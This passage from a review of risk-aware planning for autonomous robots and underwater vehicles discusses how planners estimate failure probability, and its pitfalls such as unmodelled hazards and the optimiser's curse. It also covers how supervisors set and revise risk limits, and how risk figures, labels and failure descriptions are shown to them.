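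Xiao and colleagues define risk as the probability that the robot doesn't finish its path, whether it crashes or gets stuck. To finish, it has to survive every risk at every step:

> P(failure) = 1 − the product of (1 − r) over all steps and all risks

Here r is the probability that a particular risk stops the robot at a particular step, given everything it did to get there. With twenty steps at 10% each, adding the risks gives an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 88%. The difference hardly matters when the risks are small, as with the two obstacles in the last section.

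The risk of a robot's next move can depend on how it reached its current position. The chance of hitting a nearby wall depends only on where the robot is, but the danger of a sharp turn also depends on its last few moves, and a tether can snag on any corner the robot has already rounded. Suppose a robot can reach a doorway by a path with a 1% risk that arrives at an awkward angle, or by a path with a 2% risk that arrives straight. Getting through the doorway adds about 4 percentage points of risk from the awkward angle and 1 from the straight one. The first path is safer up to the doorway, but its total risk is about 5%, compared with 3% for the second.

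Standard route-finding methods miss this because they keep only the best path to each point. Xiao and colleagues' planner keeps a separate result for each direction of arrival. It finds the safest path when risk depends on the last two steps, but cannot guarantee this when risk depends on the whole route, as it does with a tether.

They still assume that different risks at the same step are independent once the robot's history is known, and concede in a footnote that this may not always hold. For instance, falling debris could block a borehole and blind a camera at the same moment. Assuming independence usually overstates the risk when any one of several dangers would end the mission. If there are two such dangers, each with a 10% chance, the total risk is 19% if they are independent but 10% if they always occur together. The same assumption can badly understate the risk when the mission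 fails only if all of its safeguards fail. With two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, the risk is 1% if they fail independently but 10% if they always fail together.

### Hazards missing from the model

The risk estimate excludes any hazard missing from the model, however accurate the rest of the model is. Suppose the model omits fishing nets, there is a 5% chance that one lies across route A, and any vehicle that meets one is lost. The true risk on route A is then 1 − 0.995 × 0.95, or about 5.5%, while the planner's estimate is 0.5%.

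| Route | Reported risk | True risk if only A may have a net | True risk if each route may have a net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 6.9% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 12.6% |

If nets are possible only on route A, a 5% chance of them makes route B safer, as does any chance above about 1.5%. If nets are equally likely on all three routes, A is still the safest, but no route meets the supervisor's 3% limit any longer.

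A stricter limit does not protect the supervisor either. If only route A may have a net, the 3% limit leads to route B, whose actual risk is 2%. Lowering the limit to 1% leads to route A, whose actual risk is 5.5%.

### The optimiser's curse

Some errors in the risk estimate are as likely to make a plan look too safe as too dangerous. These errors may average out to zero across all the plans the planner considers, but the plan it recommends still tends to look safer than it is, because a plan is more likely to rank first if its risk was underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decision analysis in general.

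Suppose ten plans each have a true risk of 5%, and each estimate contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 3.5%. With three plans the lowest averages 4.15%, and with thirty it is close to 3%. A supervisor who always picks the plan with the lowest of ten estimates will be told to expect about 3.5% of missions to fail, but 5% will.

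The overestimate shrinks when some plans are better than others, though more slowly than the first published figures suggested. In their 2007 correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler explain that a simulation error had made the effect look too small. For three alternatives whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its value by 0.54 standard deviations on average; the original paper gave 0.22. The overestimate nearly disappears, at 0.07, only when the spacing reaches three standard deviations. A planner can therefore choose the right plan and still report too low a risk for it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, describes an article from the year after the original paper that overlapped with it considerably and also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

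The Bayesian remedy moves each estimate towards the value that past experience suggests, and moves the least reliable estimates furthest. Suppose the true risks of similar plans have averaged 5%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Raw estimate | Typical error in the estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 point | 4.25% |
| 3.0% | 2 points | 4.6% |
| 3.5% | 0.5 points | 3.8% |

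After correction, the plan with the lowest raw estimate ranks worst of the three because its estimate was the least reliable. The correction needs a sensible starting average and a realistic figure for the typical error. Both are hard to get for a vehicle that has made only a few trips.

Planners are especially exposed to the curse because they may compare thousands of candidate plans. The particle method in the last section, whose plans failed far more often than the limit allowed, is probably an example. Simulating the chosen plan again with fresh random disturbances exposes errors caused by a lucky sample, but not errors in the map. If a chart shows a channel as deeper than it is, the channel looks like a safe short cut, and an optimiser is quite likely to choose it.

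### Updating the estimate during a mission

An estimate made before launch also goes out of date. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) recalculates risk continuously from a *bow-tie diagram*, a common tool in hazard analysis. The diagram shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and the possible consequences on the right. Barriers between them can stop a threat from causing a loss of control, or a loss of control from causing an accident.

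They demonstrated it on a simulated self-driving car. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The neural network that drives the car is the barrier against both. If it fails, the car approaches the obstruction too fast, which is the loss of control, and an automatic emergency brake is the last barrier before a collision. The calculation multiplies along the chain:

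> collision rate = rate of threats × P(driving software fails) × P(emergency brake fails)

In an invented example, a car meets two threats a minute, with a 10% chance that the driving software fails to respond and a 5% chance that the brake fails too. The car would have 0.01 collisions a minute, or one every 100 minutes. If mud on a camera raises the software's failure probability to 40%, the rate becomes one every 25 minutes. ReSonAte makes this kind of adjustment using detectors for blurred and blocked cameras, a monitor that measures how far the images differ from the network's training data, and information about rain, which degrades the radar that the brake relies on.

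The researchers estimated the barrier probabilities from simulations, using 300 for the barrier against other vehicles. They then compared ReSonAte's risk estimates with the number of collisions in 608 simulated scenes with different weather and camera faults. The estimates rose and fell with the number of collisions, but were too high when ReSonAte predicted more than one collision a minute. They fitted the data much better than a single fixed rate, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, even though the researchers chose the fixed rate with hindsight. The risk calculation itself took 0.3 milliseconds.

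A second demonstration is closer to the seabed survey. When one thruster on a simulated underwater vehicle dropped to 60% efficiency, the estimated likelihood of collision rose to 25%. The vehicle redistributed the work among its other thrusters, and the estimate fell to 15%. The updated estimates are useful to a supervisor, who would otherwise have only the pre-launch figure, but the researchers had not yet checked them against a large number of runs.

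The car tests provide little evidence about small risks, because the cars averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, far more than would be acceptable on a road. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that accidents in a mature system tend to come from rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom produces. Their estimation formula also cannot give a very low failure probability from a few hundred trials. If a barrier never failed in 300 trials, the formula would still give it a failure probability of 1 in 302, or about 0.33%.

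ReSonAte also multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent, the overconfident kind of independence assumption described above. It can account for a shared cause such as heavy rain if the engineers make both barriers' probabilities depend on rain, but a shared cause they haven't thought of still makes the estimate too low. The diagram for the car covers only one hazard, collision with something in the road.

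Another approach is to check whether the planner's assumptions still hold. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) builds on a method called assumption-alignment tracking. Designers list the assumptions behind a robot's decision-making software and write a small program to check each one as the robot works. The method then looks up past trials with a similar pattern of broken assumptions. If the planner expects ten more minutes of work, and those trials took 1.5 times as long as planned, the method predicts fifteen minutes and calculates the chance of meeting the deadline.

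A check like this might have worked for the Curiosity problem, since a rover can compare how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved. It would not help with the fishing net unless the vehicle had a sensor that could detect nets and a designer had written a check for them.

Cao and colleagues added a second model that predicts whether the robot's forecast of success or failure is correct. It bases its prediction on how closely the situation resembles the training data, how confident the forecast is, how much of the predicted cost the robot has already incurred and how much of the task it has finished. They tested it on a simulated robot finding its way to a charger and on a real robot arm arranging nine blocks. Its probabilities were about as well calibrated as those from established correction methods, and it distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones much better than those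 methods did when the original model discriminated poorly.

Calibration helps a supervisor enforce a risk limit, and discrimination helps them choose between routes. If 4% of vehicles are lost on average, a planner that reports 4% for every route is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing one. A planner that reports half the true risk for every route ranks the routes correctly, but it will approve plans that break the supervisor's limit. *Recalibration* can correct the second planner by adjusting its reported figures to match the outcomes of past missions.

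Collecting enough outcomes is difficult. A team would need about 600 missions under similar conditions, all without a loss, to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.5%. Robots arranging blocks can build up a record like that, but a rover on Mars can't, and most underwater survey teams probably can't either.

### Reporting the quality of the information

If the estimate is uncertain, the planner can report that as well. In the review of risk metrics mentioned earlier, Utne calls for measures that account for uncertainty, combine information about place and time, and cover both "instantaneous" and long-term risk. Instantaneous and long-term risk can move in opposite directions. A vehicle passing close to a rock faces a high risk for a few seconds. A long detour avoids that risk but may leave the vehicle short of battery on the way home.

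In *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion* (Kondratyev, Khekert and colleagues, 2026), a system for bringing a workboat to its berth computes two separate risks. The operational risk combines the chances of events such as leaving the channel, hitting the berth or overloading a mooring line. The *integrity risk*, which reflects the quality of the information, is the chance that the system treats its own measurements as usable when their error is above the permitted limit.

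The two figures together decide how much the boat may do alone:

| | Reliable measurements | Unreliable measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Low operational risk | The boat acts automatically under supervision | The system restricts automatic action |
| High operational risk | The boat may intervene, for example by slowing down | The system asks the operator to take over and holds the boat safe |

A single risk figure would mislead in the upper right cell. The boat seems to have plenty of room there, but the sensors that show this may be wrong.

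The researchers tested the system on one boat over five days in June 2026. They made 40 runs and deliberately degraded one or more sensors in 16 of them. In those 16 runs, average operational risk rose from 0.412 while the sensors worked normally to 0.680 during the faults, and integrity risk rose from 0.210 to 0.615. The system recognised every fault in the records, with no false alarms. Comparing periods within each run makes sense because every run with a fault took place in bad weather and every run without one took place in calmer conditions.

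The integrity figure responds to faults, but it isn't a calibrated probability. It depends partly on weights that the designers chose by judgement, and many different faults produced identical average scores. The system also computes an upper bound on its position error. That bound failed once after the boat lost its satellite signal, when a supervisor would need it. The position was wrong by 1.659 metres, which was more than the bound allowed but below the 2-metre alarm limit.

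Kondratyev and colleagues could check the system for false alarms but not for missed dangers. The log marks all 260 alerts as correct, but they could not assess the 220 moments without an alert because they had not defined what would count as an adverse event at those moments. They also did not calculate how well the risk figures were calibrated.

The record of human decisions is smaller still, with two operators and 16 events. The operators accepted 14 recommendations, including two to take manual control, and overrode the other two. They took 4.83 seconds on average to respond. Both operators always had the integrity figure, so we can't tell from the log whether it improved their decisions.

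### The dispute over quantification

Some safety engineers think the methods themselves are flawed, not just the estimates. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that bow ties, fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on an outdated idea of accidents as chains of failures, which engineers try to prevent by making components more reliable or putting barriers between the links. Many modern losses come instead from parts that all work as intended but interact dangerously. Software in particular seldom breaks, but it can cause a loss by doing what its developers intended when they intended the wrong thing. For example, the ship planner in the first section may pass another vessel on the forbidden side without any broken part for a failure analysis to find.

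Leveson also points to causes that are hard to express as a failure rate. At the Texas City refinery, managers put too little weight on safety and ignored warnings before an explosion. At Bhopal, economic pressure led the plant to turn off protective equipment, including refrigeration. Leveson proposes treating safety as a control problem. Engineers would identify the constraints that keep a system out of danger, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and judge risk by how well the whole organisation enforces them.

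Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, apply the criticism to the risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity that the US military uses. They argue that analysts overlook hazards nobody can quantify, which may then go unnoticed until an accident. The objection applies more strongly to a risk-aware planner, because an analyst can still note an unquantified hazard in a report, but a hazard without a probability has no effect on the plan an optimiser chooses.

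Hartsell and colleagues accept that their bow-tie diagrams do not capture complex interactions, but consider them sufficient for many common hazards. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes extending bow ties beyond simple chains.

Probabilistic risk analysts also reply that the number need not be the only basis for a decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has used probabilistic assessments of reactors for decades, calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because it considers the figures alongside safety margins and layers of protection. This is a good defence for a regulator, but it works less well for a planner, which discards every plan above the risk limit before a person sees it.

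Their argument about priorities is harder to answer. A team with limited time and money has to deal with some hazards before others, and any ranking involves a judgement about likelihood, even if nobody writes it down. Gregorian and Yoo in effect accept this. They keep the matrix and replace probability with a grade for how well the design, warnings or training would control each hazard. The grade may be easier to judge for a new aircraft with no accident record, but a supervisor can't use it to decide whether route B is worth an extra 1.5 percentage points of risk.

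The classic reply to the problem of missing hazards comes from the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who argued in 1981 that an assessment should include one category, with its own probability, for all the scenarios the analysts have not thought of. The seabed team could estimate that probability from experience. If similar vehicles had made 200 trips and 2 had been lost to causes outside the model, the team might add about 1% to each route's risk. Routes A, B and C would then have risks of about 1.5%, 3% and 9%. This would not reveal that the net is on A or change the order of the routes, but the figures would now allow for hazards outside the model, and no route would meet a supervisor's limit of 1%.

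## How supervisors set risk limits and revise them during a mission

A planner can find the best plan for a risk limit of 1% or 0.1%, but it cannot determine which limit is right. That depends on how bad a failure would be and what supervisors would have to give up for the extra safety.

Suppose the seabed vehicle is worth $2 million and its owners care only about their average costs. If every plan takes all the risk its limit allows, lost vehicles cost them an average of $20,000 per survey under a 1% limit and $2,000 under a 0.1% limit. The stricter limit is worthwhile if it adds less than $18,000 to the other costs of a survey. A team with only one vehicle might well pay more, because losing it could end the project. Over fifty surveys, the chance of that loss is 39% under the looser limit and 5% under the stricter one.

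Sometimes no plan meets the risk limit the supervisor wants. Software can then propose changes to the requirements, as in the example of the drive with a lunch stop. *Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes a decision aid that does this for tasks of uncertain length and also identifies where the risk comes from. On the seabed survey, such a tool might show that most of the risk of missing the pickup ship comes from the return leg. The supervisor could then ask for a later pickup instead of accepting a higher risk.

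### Who bears the loss

The $18,000 calculation works only if the people who set the limit also bear the loss. If the vehicle could hit a swimmer, the swimmer bears that risk and gets none of the saving. Bass and Weber (2024), in *Toward Risk Frameworks for Autonomous Systems*, recommend that analysts consider risks to third parties as well as to those directly involved. They also cite a 2018 report by the US National Academies that advises against treating risk as a single probability. A planner that accepts several limits can partly follow this advice, with limits of perhaps 1% for losing the vehicle and one in a million for injuring a swimmer. The second limit shouldn't depend on a particular supervisor's willingness to take risks, so it makes more sense for a regulator to set it.

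Where operating data are too scarce to estimate a risk, Bass and Weber suggest comparing the mission with existing operations, or with risks so small that society generally disregards them. They also want assessments to count the dangers a machine removes. If a human diver would face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on a survey, it is probably better to send a vehicle with a 2% chance of loss, even though losing the vehicle is 200 times more likely than the diver dying. The argument is weaker when the danger moves to other people. For example, a drone can spare an inspector from climbing a tower, but it may fly over houses and endanger residents who never agreed to take on that risk.

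### What people say and what they choose

If an organisation asks supervisors how much risk they are comfortable with, their answers may not predict what they choose. Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, asked 82 people from a university campus, most of them engineers, to imagine working as grocery shoppers during the COVID-19 pandemic and choose one of three routes to the milk. The shortest took 5 minutes and passed the most sick people, the longest took 20 minutes and passed the fewest, and the third took 10 minutes. Over nine rounds, the researchers varied how many sick people each route passed, how ill they were and how likely they were to cough on the shopper. Participants then rated themselves on a standard questionnaire, with statements such as "I enjoy taking risks in most aspects of my life".

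The questionnaire scores had practically no relation to the routes people chose (p = 0.94). Participants said they gave risk more weight than time (59% against 41% on average), but they tended to choose the short, risky route. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the short route was a reasonable choice in some rounds. Still, a planner could not have used the questionnaire to predict which route a particular person wanted.

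In the paper, participants' average questionnaire score and the average riskiness of the routes they chose differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and individuals erred in both directions, some overestimating the risk they would take and others underestimating it. These figures do not support the claim in UC San Diego's news account of the study, *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?*, that people consistently underestimated the risk they would take. The participants were young and had nothing real at stake, so an experienced supervisor who is responsible for a real vehicle may know their own tolerance better.

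Another approach is to infer a supervisor's risk tolerance from their choices. A supervisor who prefers seabed route B to both A and C will accept 1.5 percentage points of risk to save one hour, but not 6 points to save a second. They may value an hour at between 1.5 and 6 points, or they may have a fixed limit of 3%. Offering a one-hour route with a 3.5% risk would help distinguish these explanations, because only someone with the fixed limit would refuse it.

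### How people weigh small probabilities

Choices can mislead too, because people do not treat probabilities as a planner does. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes a common pattern. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and a loss typically counts a little more than twice as much as an equal gain. They also tend to act as if unlikely events were more probable than they are, and likely events less probable. For losses, the theory replaces a probability p with a weight:

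> w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the figure of 0.69 from people's choices between gambles. If it were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

| Probability of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 95% | 85% |

A supervisor who followed this curve would overvalue a stricter limit. Moving from 1% to 0.1% lowers the real risk by 0.9 percentage points but lowers the weight by about 3.1. For the $2 million vehicle, the change would seem worth about $63,000 instead of $18,000.

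Kwon, Biyik and colleagues at Stanford tested the theory against a simpler model in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020). In the simpler model, people usually choose the option with the best average payoff but make random errors. Thirty people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Most people stopped in both cases, although accelerating had the better average payoff at 5%. They still preferred to stop when the researchers described the odds as 19 red lights in 380 attempts, or gave them only eight seconds to decide.

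Both models fitted the choices about equally well at 95%, but prospect theory did much better at 5%. The fitted model implied that drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and the loss from running it. They may also have been thinking of a crash, which the payoffs did not include.

In a second task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Ten people in the laboratory built the stable tower in 75% of trials, and they finished sooner when the robot's software accounted for this caution. Choosing the stable tower gave up only one point on average. With Tversky and Kahneman's standard figures, the theory's prediction depends on the reference point. It favours the unstable tower if people count from zero, but the stable one if they regard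 the 20 safe points as already theirs, because a collapse then counts as a loss.

Prospect theory is flexible enough to fit many choices after the fact. Suresh and colleagues also report that it matched their shoppers best, but their method guaranteed that it would do at least as well as the two alternatives. They scored each theory on the pattern of behaviour it could produce that fit best, and prospect theory could produce every pattern that either of the others could, plus one more.

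The distinction matters for a system that learns from a supervisor's choices. Someone who keeps rejecting plans with a 1% chance of collision may think a collision would be terrible, or may be treating 1% as if it were 4%. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated users who compared a robot's possible movements through a crowd. A learning method that allowed for prospect theory chose better movements than a simpler method when the users followed the theory, but worse ones when they took probabilities at face value. The study included no real supervisors, so a designer would still need to know how they behave.

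Supervisors may also err in the other direction. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who learn the odds from experience, instead of reading them, tend to give rare events too little weight. If each survey carries a 1% risk of loss, forty surveys have a 67% chance of finishing without one, and a team with that record could easily decide to relax its limit.

### Changing the planner's priorities during a mission

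Instructions that suited a mission at the start may not suit it an hour later. Clare's MIT master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), tested whether people do better when they can change the planner's objective during a mission. It is a useful guide to what happens when supervisors can adjust a planner under time pressure, although the experiment did not involve risk limits.

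Thirty participants each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, in two 20-minute missions to find, track and sometimes destroy hidden targets. In one mission, their orders changed every five minutes. An automated planner assigned the vehicles' tasks. One group of ten could not change the planner's priorities. A second group could choose one priority at a time from a list of five that included covering area and saving fuel, and a third could choose any combination. The table shows averages for the mission with changing orders.

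| | Fixed priorities | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes, out of 10 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Share of time the person was busy | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly reclassified | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Own rating of performance, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

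The groups did not differ significantly in overall performance or in the share of time people were busy. When orders put finding targets first, people limited to one priority found them fastest. However, three of the ten people in this group destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. People in this group also changed the priorities 28 times per mission on average, compared with 12 times in the group with a free choice.

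The third and fourth rows show striking differences in situation awareness, but about two of Clare's roughly 36 statistical tests could have given a positive result by chance. After a strict correction for this, the advantages Clare still credits to free choice over fixed priorities are in people's ratings of their own performance and confidence. People who chose freely felt they were doing better but did not measurably achieve more, so supervisors' enthusiasm for an adjustable risk limit would be poor evidence that it helps.

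Clare let participants switch each priority only on or off, because people who adjust a number from a starting value often change it too little. A risk limit has to be a number, so this problem is hard to avoid. If the software starts with a limit of 1%, a supervisor may settle on 0.5% for a mission that needs 0.01%.

### Inferring what the supervisor wants

Setting priorities by hand takes attention, so researchers have also tried to infer them from a few hints. *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes an interface for directing a search-and-rescue drone. An operator can mark places to visit or avoid, sketch an area and add an instruction such as "Go inside", or prioritise features such as trails. The software combines these hints with map data to estimate how valuable each place is to search, and a planner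 can use these estimates.

Ten public-safety workers, with a median of 13.5 years' experience, tried the software on a search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of mountains. Some gave very little input; one marked only six points on the map, while another marked 190. The software needed far less input than an established method that learns from routes the operator draws, and it inferred the workers' priorities in 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds. It also estimated the value of particular places more accurately. However, it correctly predicted the workers' choices between pairs of routes only 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the established method.

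An operator would therefore still need to check the plan. The software also infers where to search, not how much risk to the drone is acceptable. Extending it to risk limits seems possible, but a wrongly inferred limit would be harder to spot than a search area in the wrong valley.

### When to recalculate and call the supervisor

To revise a limit sensibly, a supervisor has to know that conditions have changed. The simulated rover in the first section contacted its operators when it could no longer continue within their limit. That works if the risk estimate is sound, but a planner with an outdated model can go on reporting a low risk. The method that Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, propose looks for signs that the model itself is wrong:

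1. Before the mission, the software simulates the task ten times and stores the predicted positions for each moment. It also calculates a confidence score for achieving the supervisor's goal, such as arriving within 60 seconds.
2. Every second during the mission, it compares the robot's actual position with the prediction. It calculates a *surprise index*, the model's probability of a position at least as unusual as the real one.
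3. If the index falls below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position, including any obstacles the camera has found.
4. It reports the new confidence score to the supervisor, who can let the robot continue or take control.

Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and that an index below 5% triggers a new simulation. If the robot is at 9.5 metres, the index is 62% and no new simulation runs. If it is at 8 metres, the index is 4.6% and a new simulation runs.

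The confidence score runs from 0 to 1 and depends partly on how early or late the simulated robot arrives, so it is not a probability of success. In the demonstrations, it appeared to the supervisor as a label from "very bad" to "very good". A supervisor who had set a 1% risk limit could not tell from the label whether the robot was still within that limit.

Conlon and colleagues tested the surprise index on a real robot, with 20 runs in each condition. It averaged 0.91 when the robot's model was accurate, 0.60 when the robot crossed sandbags that were missing from the model, and 0.26 when a box blocked its path. In simulation, each check took 3 milliseconds and each new assessment took 46 seconds, so the software doesn't reassess continuously. A higher threshold keeps the score more up to date but uses more computing time. They suggest a sensitive setting for a Mars rover and a less sensitive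 one for a food delivery robot, which would otherwise stop too often.

They also demonstrated the method ten times with a human supervisor. A box blocked the robot's path, the software reported "very bad confidence", and the supervisor steered the robot around the box. The software then reported "very good confidence", and the robot drove on to its goal. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew exactly what the alerts meant, so the demonstrations show that the software works but not how other people would respond.

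The software could add the box to the new simulation because the camera could recognise the box's tags. An unmodelled hazard would be harder to handle. If a fishing net caught the seabed vehicle, the vehicle would fall behind its predicted position, which would trigger a reassessment. But the new simulation would not include the net, so it could predict an easy trip home.

When supervisors revise the plan, they also need to specify whether the risk limit covers the whole survey or each leg separately. If they allow a fresh 3% risk on each of three legs, the chance of losing the vehicle somewhere on the survey can reach 8.7%. Supervisors can reasonably ignore risks the vehicle has already survived when deciding what to do next, since nothing can change them. But a team that does this on every survey will lose more vehicles than a 3% limit suggests.

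### When people step in

Supervisors can also intervene without an alert, and their timing depends on experience. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience and five had substantial experience. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by giving the robot a destination, and the researchers then simulated the outcome.

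Novices intervened significantly earlier than more experienced people, usually at a clear sign of trouble such as the robot stopping. The more experienced people gave the robot time to recover, and their interventions led it to explore more of the tunnels. The novices' interventions did not significantly improve on leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better by itself than with human help.

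Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the most experienced group 6.8 and the middle group 4.2. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, which could be done with an event-triggered alert.

The most experienced group had only five people, so the exact differences are uncertain. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The value of patience depends on how much harm a delay can do. A robot stuck in a simulated tunnel loses only time, but if an underwater vehicle were drifting towards a rock wall, the novices' habit of stepping in early might save it.

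## How options and their risks are shown to the supervisor

A planner computes far more about a plan than anyone could read. To arrive at a 2% risk for route B of the seabed survey, it may have simulated hundreds of runs or worked out the chance of a collision at hundreds of points. Whoever designs the display decides how much of this reaches the supervisor. The same route could appear in any of these forms:

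| Form | Example for route B |
|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% risk of losing the vehicle |
| Colour | Amber |
| Verbal label | "Moderate risk" |
| Success rate with a failure | 251 of 256 simulated runs succeeded; in one that failed, the current pushed the vehicle into the rock wall |
| Map of uncertainty | Shading over a stretch of seabed with few depth measurements |
| Plans side by side | B listed between A (slower and safer) and C (faster and riskier) |

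### Percentages, colours and labels

A percentage is the best of these forms for enforcing a risk limit. The supervisor can see that 2% is below a limit of 3% and is four times the risk of route A, and can work out that ten such surveys carry an 18% chance of at least one loss. A percentage does not show what would go wrong, where it would happen or how good the model is.

Suppose the planner adds a route D, which also takes 5 hours and also has a 2% risk.

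| | Route B | Route D |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing the vehicle | 2% | 2% |
| Cause | The current pushes it into a rock wall | The battery runs out on the way home |
| Early sign of trouble | Drift towards the wall in the second hour | Battery level below the plan by the fourth hour |
| Useful mitigation | Pass the wall at slack water | Keep a ship near the end of the route |

If a waiting ship could recover the vehicle three times out of four when its battery fails, the risk on route D would drop to 0.5%. Route D would then be as safe as route A and an hour faster. The ship would be little help on route B, where the vehicle would be wrecked. A supervisor who sees only "2%" for both B and D has no reason to think of the ship and no basis for choosing between the two routes.

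Colours also lose some information about the size of the risk. If green means below 1%, amber 1–5% and red above 5%, the original three routes are green, amber and red. A route with a 4.9% risk would also be amber, so a supervisor with a 3% limit could not tell from the colours that this route exceeds the limit while route B does not. A route with a 5.1% risk would be red, although it is hardly more dangerous than one at 4.9%. If the colour combines probability with severity, a likely scratch and an unlikely sinking can look the same. Colours are still useful to someone watching several vehicles who mainly needs to know which one to look at first.

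Verbal labels have the same problem with boundaries, and people also disagree about what probability a word such as "unlikely" means. Printing the range beside the word, as in "moderate (1–5%)", removes that disagreement. But a busy person can act on a label such as "dangerous" without knowing what a normal reading would be.

### Success rates and descriptions of failure

A display can show the number of trials behind a success rate, because the percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. A robot that succeeds in 4 of 5 trials and one that succeeds in 800 of 1,000 both have a success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 28% to 99% for the first robot and 77% to 82% for the second.

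Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how people without robotics training interpret a robot's success rates. They took 16 household tasks from published tests of robot arms, recruited 112 people online and analysed responses from 101 of them. For each task, participants saw some combination of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a past failure on that similar task. They rated their confidence and comfort, then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The researchers chose the outcome at random, with the probability of success set to the robot's real success rate.

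Several tasks had a success rate of 4 out of 5 but failed in very different ways. The precautions in the last column are examples.

| Task | Recorded failure | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Close the oven door | The robot misses the handle and the door stays open | Close it by hand afterwards |
| Put soup in the refrigerator | It grips the can, then stops | Check on it later |
| Lift the lid off a pan | It drops the lid, which shakes the pan | Make sure the pan is not full of hot liquid |
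| Move a pot from stove to sink | It pushes the pot towards the edge of the stove | Stay close enough to stop it |

The estimated success rate was the only item that significantly improved people's predictions of what the robot would do. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. They would have done slightly better by always expecting success, since the tasks had an average success rate of 66%. Expecting success only when the rate was above one half would have been right about 76% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, because the researchers never asked for a prediction and counted a neutral answer about confidence in the robot as a prediction of failure.

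After the tasks, 63% of participants agreed that descriptions of the robot's estimated failures were useful, and 71% said the same of descriptions of past failures on similar tasks. The figures for the two success rates were 79% and 84%. The failure descriptions made people feel better informed but did not make them more comfortable with the robot or better at predicting success.

Descriptions of how a robot might fail may still be worth showing to the supervisor. A description of how a pot might fall does little to help someone predict whether it will fall. It could help them decide where to stand, but the experiment did not ask participants how they would prepare. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a person who learns that a robot may drop a vase and gets ready to catch it. In their smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot put soup cans on a shelf, and some raised concerns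 that a success rate does not address. One worried about a can falling on a tiled floor, and another wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone.

A list of past failures can also be empty. The robot wiped a cutting board successfully in all five trials, so participants saw a success rate of 100% and no failure description. A robot that succeeds only 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all five trials. Even with a long record, a supervisor can't assume the most common failure is the worst, and Sheidlower and colleagues recommend reporting both.

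A seabed planner could produce descriptions of this kind from its simulations. With 256 runs and a 2% risk, it would have about five failures to replay, which might be enough to show that route B fails at the wall and route D fails on the return trip.

### Maps of uncertainty

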